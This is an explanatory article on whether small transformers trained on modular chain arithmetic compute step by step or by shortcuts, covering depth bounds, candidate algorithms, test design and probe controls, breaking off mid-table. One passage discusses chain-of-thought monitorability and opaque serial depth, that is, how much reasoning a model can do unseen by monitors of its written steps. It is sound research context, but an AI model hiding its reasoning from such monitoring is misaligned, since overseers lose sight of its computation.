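# Shortcut and sequential circuits in small transformers trained on arithmetic

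## Small transformers, arithmetic tasks and the question of how an answer is computed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers also train very small transformers on nothing but arithmetic and then take them apart, to find out what procedure the training has produced. A correct answer does not settle that, because quite different procedures can lead to it. Take this problem:

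a=6+2, b=3-a, c=4+b. What is c?

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, a whole number from 0 to 22. Here a is 8, b is -5, which becomes 18 (-5 + 23), and c is 22. A chain task is any problem of this kind, where each variable depends on the one before it and the question asks for the last. The values 8 and 18 are intermediate results, which a solver needs on the way to the answer.

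A network could reach 22 by computing each variable in turn, getting 8, then 18, then 22. It could also combine the last two operations, "subtract from 3, then add 4", into "subtract from 7" while it is still adding 6 and 2. It would then compute 7-8=-1, which is 22 modulo 23, without ever computing b. A third possibility is that the network ignores the variables and adds up the numbers with the signs printed in front of them. That gives the wrong answer here, but it would give the right one if the middle equation were b=a-3 instead of b=3-a.

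| Procedure | With b=3-a | With b=a-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out each variable in turn | 8, 18, **22** | 8, 5, **9** |
| Merge the operations, then apply them to a | 7-8 = **22** | 8+1 = **9** |
| Add the numbers with their printed signs | 6+2+3+4 = **15** | 6+2-3+4 = **9** |

The crude sum is called number chaining. It fails on b=3-a because a is a variable subtrahend, a variable that the equation subtracts. The minus sign should reverse the sign of every number that went into a, but number chaining leaves the 6 and the 2 positive. Premise order, the order in which the prompt lists the equations, does not affect number chaining because a sum is the same in any order. Premise order can matter a good deal for a network that works through the variables one at a time, because an equation may appear before the value it depends on.

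### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In a chain task each letter, number and symbol is one token, so an equation with its comma takes six. At each token position the network keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer writes until a later layer removes it. In small models the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions, enough for different layers to keep different information separate.

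Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention consists of several heads working side by side, and their job is to carry information from one position to another. What a head adds at position *i* is

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*. The weights $A_{ij}$ fix where the head looks, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what it copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate matters, so an analyst has to ask about both. In the models that concern us a position can look only at itself and at earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) moves nothing. It applies the same nonlinear function to each position by itself, a division of labour that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) sets out in the same terms.

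This suggests a mechanism for computing b=3-a. When the network processes the a, an attention head would copy the value 8 from its earlier position, and an MLP would compute 18 from 3 and 8. The copying requires variable binding, a link between a variable's name and its value that lets the network retrieve the value later. Whether a given network does any of this is an empirical question.

Within one pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. A procedure whose steps depend on one another therefore needs successive layers, and depth limits the number of successive steps. The number of layers is only a rough measure of this limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, their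 upper bound on the longest chain of these operations is 4,490. One layer might carry out several steps of a problem, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a layer has to be exponentially wide to carry out many steps without exploiting any structure in them.

A model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes input to the first layer, so a model that has written "a=8, b=18" can use all its layers to compute c. This written-out reasoning is usually called chain of thought. Implicit reasoning is multi-step computation in the network's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it runs, without writing out the steps.

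### Why small models, and why arithmetic

In arithmetic tasks, a researcher can use a few lines of code to compute every intermediate value for any prompt in advance, along with the value a rival procedure would have at the same point. Factual questions offer much less control. A model asked for the capital of the country that contains a given city may answer correctly without working out the country, if the city and the capital appeared together often enough in its training text.

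Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, chose chain tasks partly for this reason. They trained a standard 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights, using only problems they generated. The modulus of 23 kept each number to a single token and the sums small, so that errors would reflect reasoning more than calculation. The training set held every possible one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, and each template appeared with two sets of variable names. With only one set per template, the network did not generalise even to familiar templates with new variable names.

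This control over the data lets researchers build tests that a network cannot pass from memory. For problems of the same length as in training, Lin and colleagues removed any test problem whose first two steps matched those of a training problem, even if the variable names differed. If the network had seen f=1+2, s=3-f, then no test problem could begin a=1+2, b=3-a, because the network might recall the value of b. They also tested on problems of six and seven steps, longer than any in training.

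Neither test identifies the procedure a network uses. In their data, a quarter of the steps after the first contain a variable subtrahend, so a network that had learned only number chaining would solve about 56 per cent of three-step problems and 32 per cent of five-step ones, plus a few by luck. Judged by the totals alone, it could be mistaken for a network that works step by step and makes more errors as problems get longer. Failure on longer problems is also ambiguous, because a true step-by-step procedure fails too once a problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out. A problem can also be longer because it has more operations or because it has a longer run of dependencies. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that transformers could handle programs with more operations than those in training, provided the longest run of dependencies leading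 to the queried variable was no longer than before. In a chain task, the number of equations and the run of dependencies grow together, which removes that ambiguity.

So finding out how a transformer computes an answer requires looking inside it, which is feasible when the model is small. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, because they thought the simplest models were the place to find patterns that might recur in larger ones. Even small transformers can still be hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers because they had had much less success in understanding them, and in arithmetic those layers are a natural place for the calculation to happen. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a wide range of step-by-step problems, but could interpret only a small number of simple models.

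### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The literature uses "shortcut" in two largely unrelated senses. Liu and colleagues define it by depth. If a process runs for T steps, each acting on the state left by the last, a transformer with T layers could give each step its own layer. A shortcut does the same job with a depth that grows more slowly than T. It is right on every input up to the given length, so this report calls it an exact shortcut. The basic idea is to merge steps, as when "subtract from 3" followed by "add 4" becomes "subtract from 7". For long chains, an associative scan combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂(T) layers. Three steps need two rounds of combining, which saves little, but a hundred steps need only seven. Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of logarithmic depth exists for every process with finitely many states,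 which includes a chain task modulo 23.

Other papers use "shortcut" as a criticism. The title of *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* refers to heuristic shortcuts, which are rules, such as number chaining, that give the right answer on only some of the possible inputs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the word the same way when it describes implicit reasoning as brittle and "susceptible to shortcut solutions".

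Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing two senses of "shortcut". Liu and colleagues present the learning of shortcuts as a form of competence. On 19 different processes run for 100 steps, their networks of at most 16 layers exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on fresh sequences, counting the best of 20 training runs. Lin and colleagues present it as a form of failure. The results are compatible. A network with 16 layers cannot compute 100 steps at one step per layer, so one that succeeds must be using a more compact method. Five steps fit easily into 12 layers, so nothing forces the network to compress them. Yet Lin and colleagues cite the earlier paper in a sentence about models that "rely on shortcuts or shallow heuristics", as though its solutions were shallow. They also extend the word to taking equations in a fixed order, which in their experiments goes with genuine step-by-step computation.

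The two senses of "shortcut" are connected, because an exact shortcut that a network has only partly learned behaves like a heuristic one. Parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is an example. A sequential method reads the string bit by bit and flips one bit of memory at each 1. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once and take the remainder on division by 2, which is an exact shortcut. But an MLP has to learn the remainders from examples, and nothing ensures that it is right for counts absent from training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on strings where the number of 1s was rare in training. Calling a network's method exact therefore requires knowing both the algorithm and the range of inputs on which the network carries it out.

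### Circuits, probes and patches

A circuit is a set of model components that together perform some computation. A sequential circuit follows the steps of a problem in order, computing each intermediate result from the previous one. On the problem at the start, a sequential circuit must represent the intermediate result 18 somewhere, while a network that merges operations need not. Researchers use two main methods to try to detect this difference.

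A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, for instance the value of b from the residual stream at the end of its equation. Activation patching tests whether the network uses such a quantity. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. This is called an interchange intervention when the researcher first works out what a hypothesised algorithm predicts for the swap. Suppose the other prompt begins a=1+2, so a is 3. If the activation encodes the value of a, and later steps rely on it, copying it into the original run should change the answer from 22 to 4.

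A probe can sometimes read a value from a model's state even though replacing that state has no effect. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) asked a language model for the capital of the country where a given city lies. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the last token of the prompt could read the country, which the model never writes, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. Replacing the whole state at that token changed nothing. A readable value may also just reflect the inputs. In a separate set of prompts, every token that Shalev Merin varied, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last position. A probe that finds 18 might therefore be recovering it from traces of the 6, the 2 and the 3.

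### Why the procedure matters

A model that reaches correct answers by a wrong method fails on inputs that its tests did not cover. For example, number chaining would score perfectly on any test that happened to include no variable subtrahends.

The other worry is about oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see an opportunity for AI safety in reading what models write as they reason, partly because long serial computation has to pass through the written text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that across open-weight models their version of this measure correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown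 slowly. But exact shortcuts let the same number of layers get through many more steps of a problem, so how far a model can get without writing out its reasoning depends on the problem as well as on the model's depth.

Some current models can answer questions that call for several steps of reasoning without writing any of it down. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, describes 24 questions put to two OpenAI models with no written reasoning. In one, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30 per cent of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20 per cent and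 Sol to zero. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. Its author suspects that the improvement comes from looping, which means running information through the same layers more than once, but accepts that Astra may reach some answers without taking every step.

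## Listing the algorithms a model could use and finding problems that separate them

Before examining a network's internals, a researcher can list every algorithm it might plausibly have learned, work out what each would answer, and look for problems on which the answers differ. A high score by the network supports one algorithm only if the others would have scored lower on the same problems.

### Five candidates for a chain task

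The crudest candidate is memorisation. If every operand can be any number from 0 to 22, there are 1,058 possible first equations and 92 possible forms for each later one. That makes about 76 billion five-step problems, not counting the choice of variable letters. Lin and colleagues trained on 25,000 of them, so a network that stored whole problems would fail on nearly every new one. A network could more plausibly store the beginnings of problems, since there are only about 97,000 different two-step beginnings and the 100,000 multi-step training templates probably cover many of them. But no test problem may start with the same two steps as a training problem, so stored beginnings would not help.

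The other candidates calculate the answer. They include an associative scan, a step-by-step method that uses one layer per step, and number chaining, which adds all the numbers at once. An exact method, called the signed sum here and derived below, also adds them all at once but corrects their signs.

| Algorithm | Problems it gets right | Layers for 4 steps | 8 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
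| Memorisation | Those seen in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number chaining | Those without variable subtrahends | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step by step | All | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| Associative scan | All | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Signed sum | All | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These counts leave out the roughly one layer a network needs to gather the six tokens of an equation at one position. They also come from idealised constructions, and the single-layer entries assume unlimited width, so a trained network might need more layers or fewer. For a 12-layer network, depth rules out none of the five algorithms until problems reach 13 steps.

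### What depth allows

Liu and colleagues study processes with a finite set of states, in which each input gives a rule for moving from the current state to the next. In a chain task modulo 23, the states are the 23 possible values and each equation gives a rule. Their shortcuts have depth o(T), meaning that the depth divided by the sequence length T approaches zero as T grows. Memorisation could meet this definition with a few enormously wide layers, so they also want the width to grow at most polynomially in T.

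Their logarithmic-depth construction uses ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers and stores rules instead of states. A rule lists the next state for each of the 23 states, and an MLP can merge two rules into one. The first layer merges each position's rule with the rule one position back, the second merges rules two positions apart, and the third merges rules four positions apart. After seven layers, the last position holds a single rule that covers up to 128 steps. For 23 states, the construction needs 48 numbers at each position, far fewer than a small GPT-2 has.

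In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out that the construction needs different weights for each input length and leaves out the residual connections of a real transformer. Their own version keeps those connections and takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n inputs, or 33 layers for 100 inputs. If the same weights have to work at every length, 100 inputs take 65 layers. For eight steps, the formula gives 17 layers, more than twice what a step-by-step method needs. A network trained on short chains therefore has little to gain in depth from a scan, although a particular task might allow a simpler scan than theirs.

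Some processes need even less depth. Liu and colleagues prove that for every solvable process, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. Roughly, a process is solvable if it breaks down into counters that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and memory cells that hold the last value written. The general construction is impractical because the bound on its width grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, but constructions for particular cases can be much narrower.

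Their lower bound rules out handling non-solvable processes on long inputs with a fixed number of layers, if the width stays polynomial in the input length and the numbers inside the network have limited precision. The bound assumes that fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates (TC⁰) cannot do everything that logarithmic-depth circuits (NC¹) can, a conjecture most complexity theorists believe. The smallest non-solvable group is A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

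### The signed sum for addition and subtraction modulo 23

Chain tasks with addition and subtraction are in the easy category. Liu and colleagues tested smaller tasks of the same kind but not these, so the following argument is derived from their results.

Each equation after the first does one of two things to the previous variable x. It either adds a number, giving x+k, or subtracts x from a number, giving k-x. (Subtracting 3 is the same as adding 20.) Merging two of these operations always gives another of the same two forms:

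| First operation | Next operation | Merged operation |
|---|---|---|
| x+k | x+m | x+(k+m) |
| x+k | m-x | (m-k)-x |
| k-x | x+m | (k+m)-x |
| k-x | m-x | x+(m-k) |

There are 23 operations of each form, 46 in all. They combine in the same way as the rotations and reflections of a regular 23-sided polygon, which form the dihedral group of order 46. Applying them in a different sequence can change the result. For example, "subtract from 3, then add 4" gives 7-x, but "add 4, then subtract from 3" gives -1-x. The group is still solvable because it breaks down into a counter modulo 23 and a two-position switch, flipped or not.

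To get a formula for the answer, write each equation as

$$x_t = s_t\,x_{t-1} + k_t$$

where $s_t$ is -1 if the equation has a variable subtrahend and 1 if it does not, and $k_t$ is the equation's number with its printed sign. For the first equation, $k_1$ is the sum or difference of its two numbers. Substituting each equation into the next gives

$$x_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (-1)^{F_t}\,k_t \pmod{23}$$

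where $F_t$ is the number of variable subtrahends in the equations after equation t. In words, a number's sign flips once for every later step that subtracts a variable. Number chaining is the same formula with every $F_t$ set to zero.

In a=6+2, b=3-a, c=4+b, only the 6 and the 2 come before an equation that subtracts a variable, so only their signs flip. The signed sum is -(6+2)+3+4 = -1, or 22 modulo 23, while number chaining gives 15. If the last equation is c=4-b instead, the signs of the 6 and the 2 flip twice and the sign of the 3 flips once. The signed sum is then (6+2)-3+4 = 9, while number chaining still gives 15. Working step by step also gives 9, since b is 18 and 4-18 is -14, which is 9 modulo 23.

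Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so at the first equation the network has no information about how many flips are still to come. Liu and colleagues solve this problem for dihedral groups in general, using the example of a car on a circular road that can drive forwards or reverse its direction. Applied to a chain task, their method counts the flips up to and including each equation and changes the sign of that equation's number if the count is odd. It then adds the signed numbers and changes the sign of the total if the whole problem has an odd number of flips. In the first example the flip counts are 0, 1 and 1, so the sum is 8-3-4 = 1, and changing its sign gives -1, or 22. The construction uses one layer to count, one to change signs, one to add and one to change the sign back, so it needs four layers for a chain of any length.

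This method and the step-by-step one always give the same answer, but they pass through different values. In the first example, the running totals are 8, 5 and 1, while the step-by-step values are 8, 18 and 22. Researchers can look for these values with probes and patching. However, changing the sign of 5 gives 18, so a network that keeps both the running total and the flip count has enough information to work out b, even if it never does so.

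### How few layers are enough

Counting flips is the parity problem, which is addition modulo 2, and adding the numbers is the same kind of problem modulo 23. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer can solve either problem by using attention to get the total and the MLP to look up the remainder. The lookup needs more MLP units as problems get longer, and their construction uses 9,200 units for sums modulo 23 over 100 steps.

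Later work shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. Parity is sensitive to all n bits of a string, because changing any one of them changes the answer. They show that the output of a one-layer transformer is sensitive, on average, to only about √n bits, up to logarithmic factors. Two layers are the minimum, and the paper also gives a four-layer construction that avoids the unrealistic assumptions of earlier ones.

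Hsu (2026) shows in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that if the layer's heads feed into a ratio of two polynomials, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomials must be at least n/4. A similar but slightly weaker bound holds for ordinary MLPs.

The limit also applies to chain tasks, because a network that solves every chain task also solves parity. If a chain starts with a=0+1 and each later equation either adds 0 to the previous variable or subtracts that variable from 0, the answer is 1 when the number of subtractions is even and 22 when it is odd. But for chains of five or seven steps, an ordinary MLP is large enough to do the lookup, and the lower bound concerns very long inputs, so it does not rule out a one-layer sum in a small model.

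### Whether training finds these methods

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The reversible car is the closest to a chain task among the 100-step processes on which Liu and colleagues trained their networks, though its road has three or four places instead of 23. With four places, the best two-layer network was right 98.0 per cent of the time and the best three-layer network 100 per cent. A pairwise scan would have needed seven layers, so these networks must have found a method that needs fewer, presumably one closer to the signed sum. They also used fewer layers than the four in the construction. This is possible because the MLP in the layer that counts the flips can also change the signs, and the MLP in the layer that adds can also do the final change.

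Non-solvable groups needed more depth. The best networks needed seven layers to reach 99 per cent on A₅ and 13 on S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on A₅, with up to 24 layers, and found that each doubling of the length a network could handle took about 4.8 more layers, which fits the predicted logarithmic growth. But their fitted line predicts about 16 layers for 100 steps, more than twice the seven that Liu and colleagues needed. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used only three of the 60 rearrangements in A₅ as inputs. The depth needed evidently depends on details of the task that the theorems leave out.

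Three features of Liu and colleagues' experiments make their results look better than they would on a chain task. They averaged accuracy over all 100 positions, including the easy early ones. They also supplied the correct state at every position during training, whereas a chain task gives only the final answer. When they hid most of the states, accuracy fell considerably on S₅ but not much on parity. Finally, their headline figures are from the best of 20 runs. For parity with 12 layers, the best run reached 100 per cent, while the median run reached only 86.4.

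Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, are more pessimistic about parity. Their small transformers failed to fit even the training data, which they attribute to the difficulty of training rather than the limits of the architecture. The difference in supervision may partly explain the gap. They also compared the predictions of seven theories with trained models and found that predictions of "hard" were right much more often than predictions of "easy", because "easy" usually rests on a hand-built network that training may never find. An exact method with a low layer count therefore belongs on the list, but a low count is weak evidence that a network will learn it.

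### What shuffled premises add

So far the equations have come in order. Suppose instead that the prompt reads c=4+b, a=6+2, b=3-a. Any exact method has to work out the order of the chain, because the sign of each number depends on which equations come later in the chain, regardless of where they appear in the prompt.

This is hard over long chains. Suppose a shuffled chain starts from 0, one later equation adds 1, another subtracts its variable from 0, and the rest add 0. The answer is 22 if the subtraction comes after the 1 in the chain and 1 if it comes before. A network that solves all shuffled chains can therefore tell which of two equations comes first, however many links lie between them. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that, if standard conjectures hold, transformers of fixed depth cannot decide whether a path connects two points in graphs of unlimited size, but logarithmic depth is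 enough. A shuffled chain is a simple graph, a single path, but following it still seems to need depth that grows with its length. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction that follows k links in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, and a lower bound of the same order that also depends on a conjecture. So shuffling probably rules out a four-layer signed sum for chains of unlimited length.

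At five steps, the method needs only a few extra layers, and a 12-layer network has enough. If such a network fails on short shuffled problems, it probably didn't learn the method in training. Number chaining avoids the extra computation, so training tends to favor it whenever it gives the right answer often enough. Lin and colleagues concluded that their network used number chaining instead when they shuffled the premises.

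### Choosing the test problems

A researcher can compute the answer each algorithm on the list would give to every test problem, then discard the problems on which different algorithms agree by accident. For example, if a problem subtracts exactly one variable, number chaining still gives the right answer when that variable is 0, which happens in about one such problem in 23. On the remaining problems, wrong answers also help identify the algorithm. A network that answers 15 to a=6+2, b=3-a, c=4+b is probably chaining numbers, while one that answers 21 is doing something else.

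The list should include half-learned versions of the exact methods. For example, a network might flip the sign of everything before the last variable subtrahend but ignore the sign flips from earlier ones. This works on every problem with at most one variable subtrahend, so only problems with two or more can reveal the error. On a=6+2, b=3-a, c=4-b, it gives -(6+2+3)+4 = -7, or 16 modulo 23, instead of 9.

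Irrelevant equations help detect other rules. Adding d=5+7 to an easy problem gives a=6+2, b=a-3, d=5+7, c=4+b. The answer is still 9, but number chaining now gives 21, even though the problem never subtracts a variable. A network that simply uses the result of the previous equation gives 4+12 = 16. Lin and colleagues' problems contain no irrelevant equations. They note that a network that always receives the equations in order doesn't need to track variables, because the value it needs always comes from the previous step.

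Holding out operand pairs tests whether a network computes results or looks them up in a learned table. If the training data never include 3-8 in any form, a network that has only learned a table should fail on b=3-a when a is 8. Lin and colleagues included every one-step problem in the training set, so their network could have learned such a table. It could still reason step by step by looking up the result of each step in order. A researcher who holds out pairs should also test them as one-step problems, to avoid mistaking a missing table entry for a failure of step-by-step reasoning.

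Operands can separate two exact methods only if the network carries them out imperfectly, but networks usually do, and each method has its own weak points. A step-by-step network that reduces every result modulo 23 never produces a sum above 44. A network that adds all six numbers of a five-step problem before taking the remainder can produce totals as high as 132, and totals near the extremes are rare in training. The second network should therefore make more errors than the first on problems of familiar length with unusually large totals. Liu and colleagues' parity networks failed in this way on rare counts of 1s, while a recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and updates a memory, stayed perfect even as the share of 1s varied from 5 to 95 per cent. The test is not decisive, because a network that represents numbers in a form that wraps around at 23 could add them all at once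 without producing a large total.

Testing on longer problems is the most popular method and one of the hardest to interpret, because networks can run out of layers but can also fail for reasons unrelated to their algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested their parity transformers on strings of up to 128 bits, and accuracy fell sharply beyond the training length of 40. Shifting the position numbers by a random amount during training helped a great deal but did not fully solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions had caused part of the failure. Altabaa and colleagues also find that position encoding strongly affects whether a model handles longer inputs, and that different tasks need different encodings. A useful control is to pad a short problem with irrelevant equations until it is as long as the long ones. If accuracy drops on the padded problems too, the number of steps is not the only cause.

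Variable names and positions can also reveal the order of the steps. If the variables are always a, b and c, a network can infer the order from the alphabet, so Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random letters. If the needed value is always on the same line of the prompt, a network can fetch it by line number and ignore its name. Shuffling the premises and varying the number of irrelevant equations remove that cue.

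Finally, a researcher should report accuracy separately by number of steps, number of variable subtrahends and premise order, because an overall average mixes problems on which the candidate algorithms agree with problems on which they differ. Lin and colleagues did this with 100 problems in each group. Groups of that size can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a difference of five percentage points, which is about the standard error when accuracy is near 50%.

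## Reading intermediate results with probes

Researchers tell the exact methods apart by probing for the intermediate values each one computes. On a=6+2, b=3-a, c=4+b, a probe at the second equation might find 18, the step-by-step value, or 5, the signed sum's running total.

### Fitting probes and mapping the results

A researcher runs the trained network on several thousand problems and saves the residual stream at every token position after every layer. The researcher then picks a target, such as the value of b, and fits a probe to predict it from the vectors at one position and one layer. For a chain task modulo 23, a linear probe computes

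$$\hat{v} = \underset{v}{\arg\max}\ (w_v \cdot h + \beta_v)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector and each value $v$ from 0 to 22 has its own weights $w_v$ and constant $\beta_v$. The prediction is the value with the highest score. Blind guessing would be right 4.3 per cent of the time.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, applied this procedure to large pretrained models that solve short chains of equations by writing out the steps. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of position, layer and variable, training on 10,000 problems and testing on 2,000. No expression, such as 1+2, appeared in both sets, so the probes could not memorise results. A variable counted as readable from the first position where the probe at any layer was more than 90 per cent accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, every value that had to be calculated and was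 needed for the answer became readable only after the model had begun writing.

Before the writing began, probes for one two-step value scored 17.8 per cent in five of the nine models, above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. The identical scores suggest that the probes had only learned which digit was most common.

Plotting probe accuracy by position and layer shows where each value becomes readable. For three equations of six tokens, 12 layers and three variables, the plot requires 648 probes, and about 32 of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the best layer on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a probe that reads b before the equation for b has started points to a flaw in the data.

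### What different algorithms should show

When the equations are in order, a probe on a sequential circuit should be able to read a at the end of its equation, b in a deeper layer at the end of the next equation, and c in a still deeper layer at the end of the one after that. These points should form a staircase on the map.

Probes can distinguish between two exact algorithms when their intermediate values differ enough. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a²-b² modulo 113, which can also be computed as (a+b)(a-b). Linear probes read a² and -b² almost perfectly but did no better than the baseline on a+b and a-b. Interventions on the network also indicated that it was subtracting squares.

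A probe has to target the value that the algorithm would need. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) probes for the inner value $a^x$ in a transformer that computes $b^{a^x}$ modulo a prime P. Powers of $b$ modulo P repeat whenever the exponent grows by P-1, so the relevant value is $a^x$ modulo P-1, not modulo P. Probes could read this value when a curriculum had presented the subtasks first, but did so less well otherwise.

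### When a linear probe finds nothing

A network can hold all the information needed to determine a value in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose a signed-sum network stores its running total in one part of the residual stream and the parity of its sign-flip count in another. At the second equation of the example, a total of 5 and an odd count mean that b is 18. A linear probe scores each candidate by adding a contribution from the total to a contribution from the count. To read b, it would have to score 18 above 5 for "5, odd" and "18, even", but 5 above 18 for "5, even" and "18, odd". Both pairs add up the same four contributions, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe could find the 18, but only by doing a step that the network had not done.

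Probing gave similar results for Othello, a board game with black and white discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only on lists of moves. Linear probes for the colour of each square did poorly, and nonlinear ones did much better. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes still got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, so the probes' flexibility alone did not explain their success. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes became highly accurate by layer 4. A disc's colour depends on its owner and whose turn it is, just as b depends on the total and the flip count.

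Numbers are also difficult to probe because language models often store them as positions on circles. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes that output a single number did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, although other probes recovered the model's output. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) concludes that earlier work strongly underestimated how precisely models store numbers.

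A linear regression can fail to recover numbers arranged on a circle. When the numbers 0 to 22 are spaced evenly around a circle in order, a linear regression on their coordinates has an R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) of only 0.61. If successive numbers sit five places apart, R² falls to 0.03. A linear probe with a separate score for each of the 23 numbers identifies every number on both circles, so it is the better choice for modular arithmetic. Even so, a probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the information a layer holds, as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out.

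### Controls for high scores

A probe might read a in a=6+2 with 75 per cent accuracy even if the network had done no modular arithmetic. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 22 run from 0 to 44, and a linear probe given only the two plain numbers can find the right remainder for every sum from 11 to 33. Those sums cover 397 of the 529 possible pairs. A researcher should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs and compare the scores.

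Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a formula:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. In transformers trained to pool the results of several studies, a change in the data cut one probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so U changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82. In exact arithmetic, the full input determines every intermediate result, so the ceiling is 1 and, for a given probe score, U depends only on the choice of floor.

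Probes are especially misleading when their target depends on a single token. In another of Lepori and colleagues' experiments, a transformer learned a²+b modulo 113. Linear probes read b² with 100 per cent accuracy from the start of training, although the task does not require it. They could do so because any representation that identifies the token b also identifies b².

Another control repeats the analysis on untrained copies of the network, because random layers can preserve much of the information in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. If k of B randomly initialised copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1+k)/(B+1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer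 of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer.

Training a probe on random labels tests whether the probe has learned the real task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random but fixed label and trained probes to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so it was barely better at the real task but far better at memorising random labels.

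In arithmetic, the equivalent control task assigns a random value to each pair of operands. Kudo and colleagues held out expressions, which blocks the same kind of memorisation more directly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops sharply when the probe reads a random model, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

A probe can pass all these controls and still find a value the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, largely because of word embeddings learned elsewhere. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 from scratch on word problems with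 arithmetic modulo 23. Their probes could read which quantities depended on which, even for quantities the solution did not need.

### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the difference between a readable value and a used one on an arithmetic task with an obvious step-by-step solution. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is the digit of N at that position in base B:

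$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For N=255 and B=16, the formula suggests these stages:

| D | $B^D$ | $N/B^D$ | Rounded down | Remainder modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
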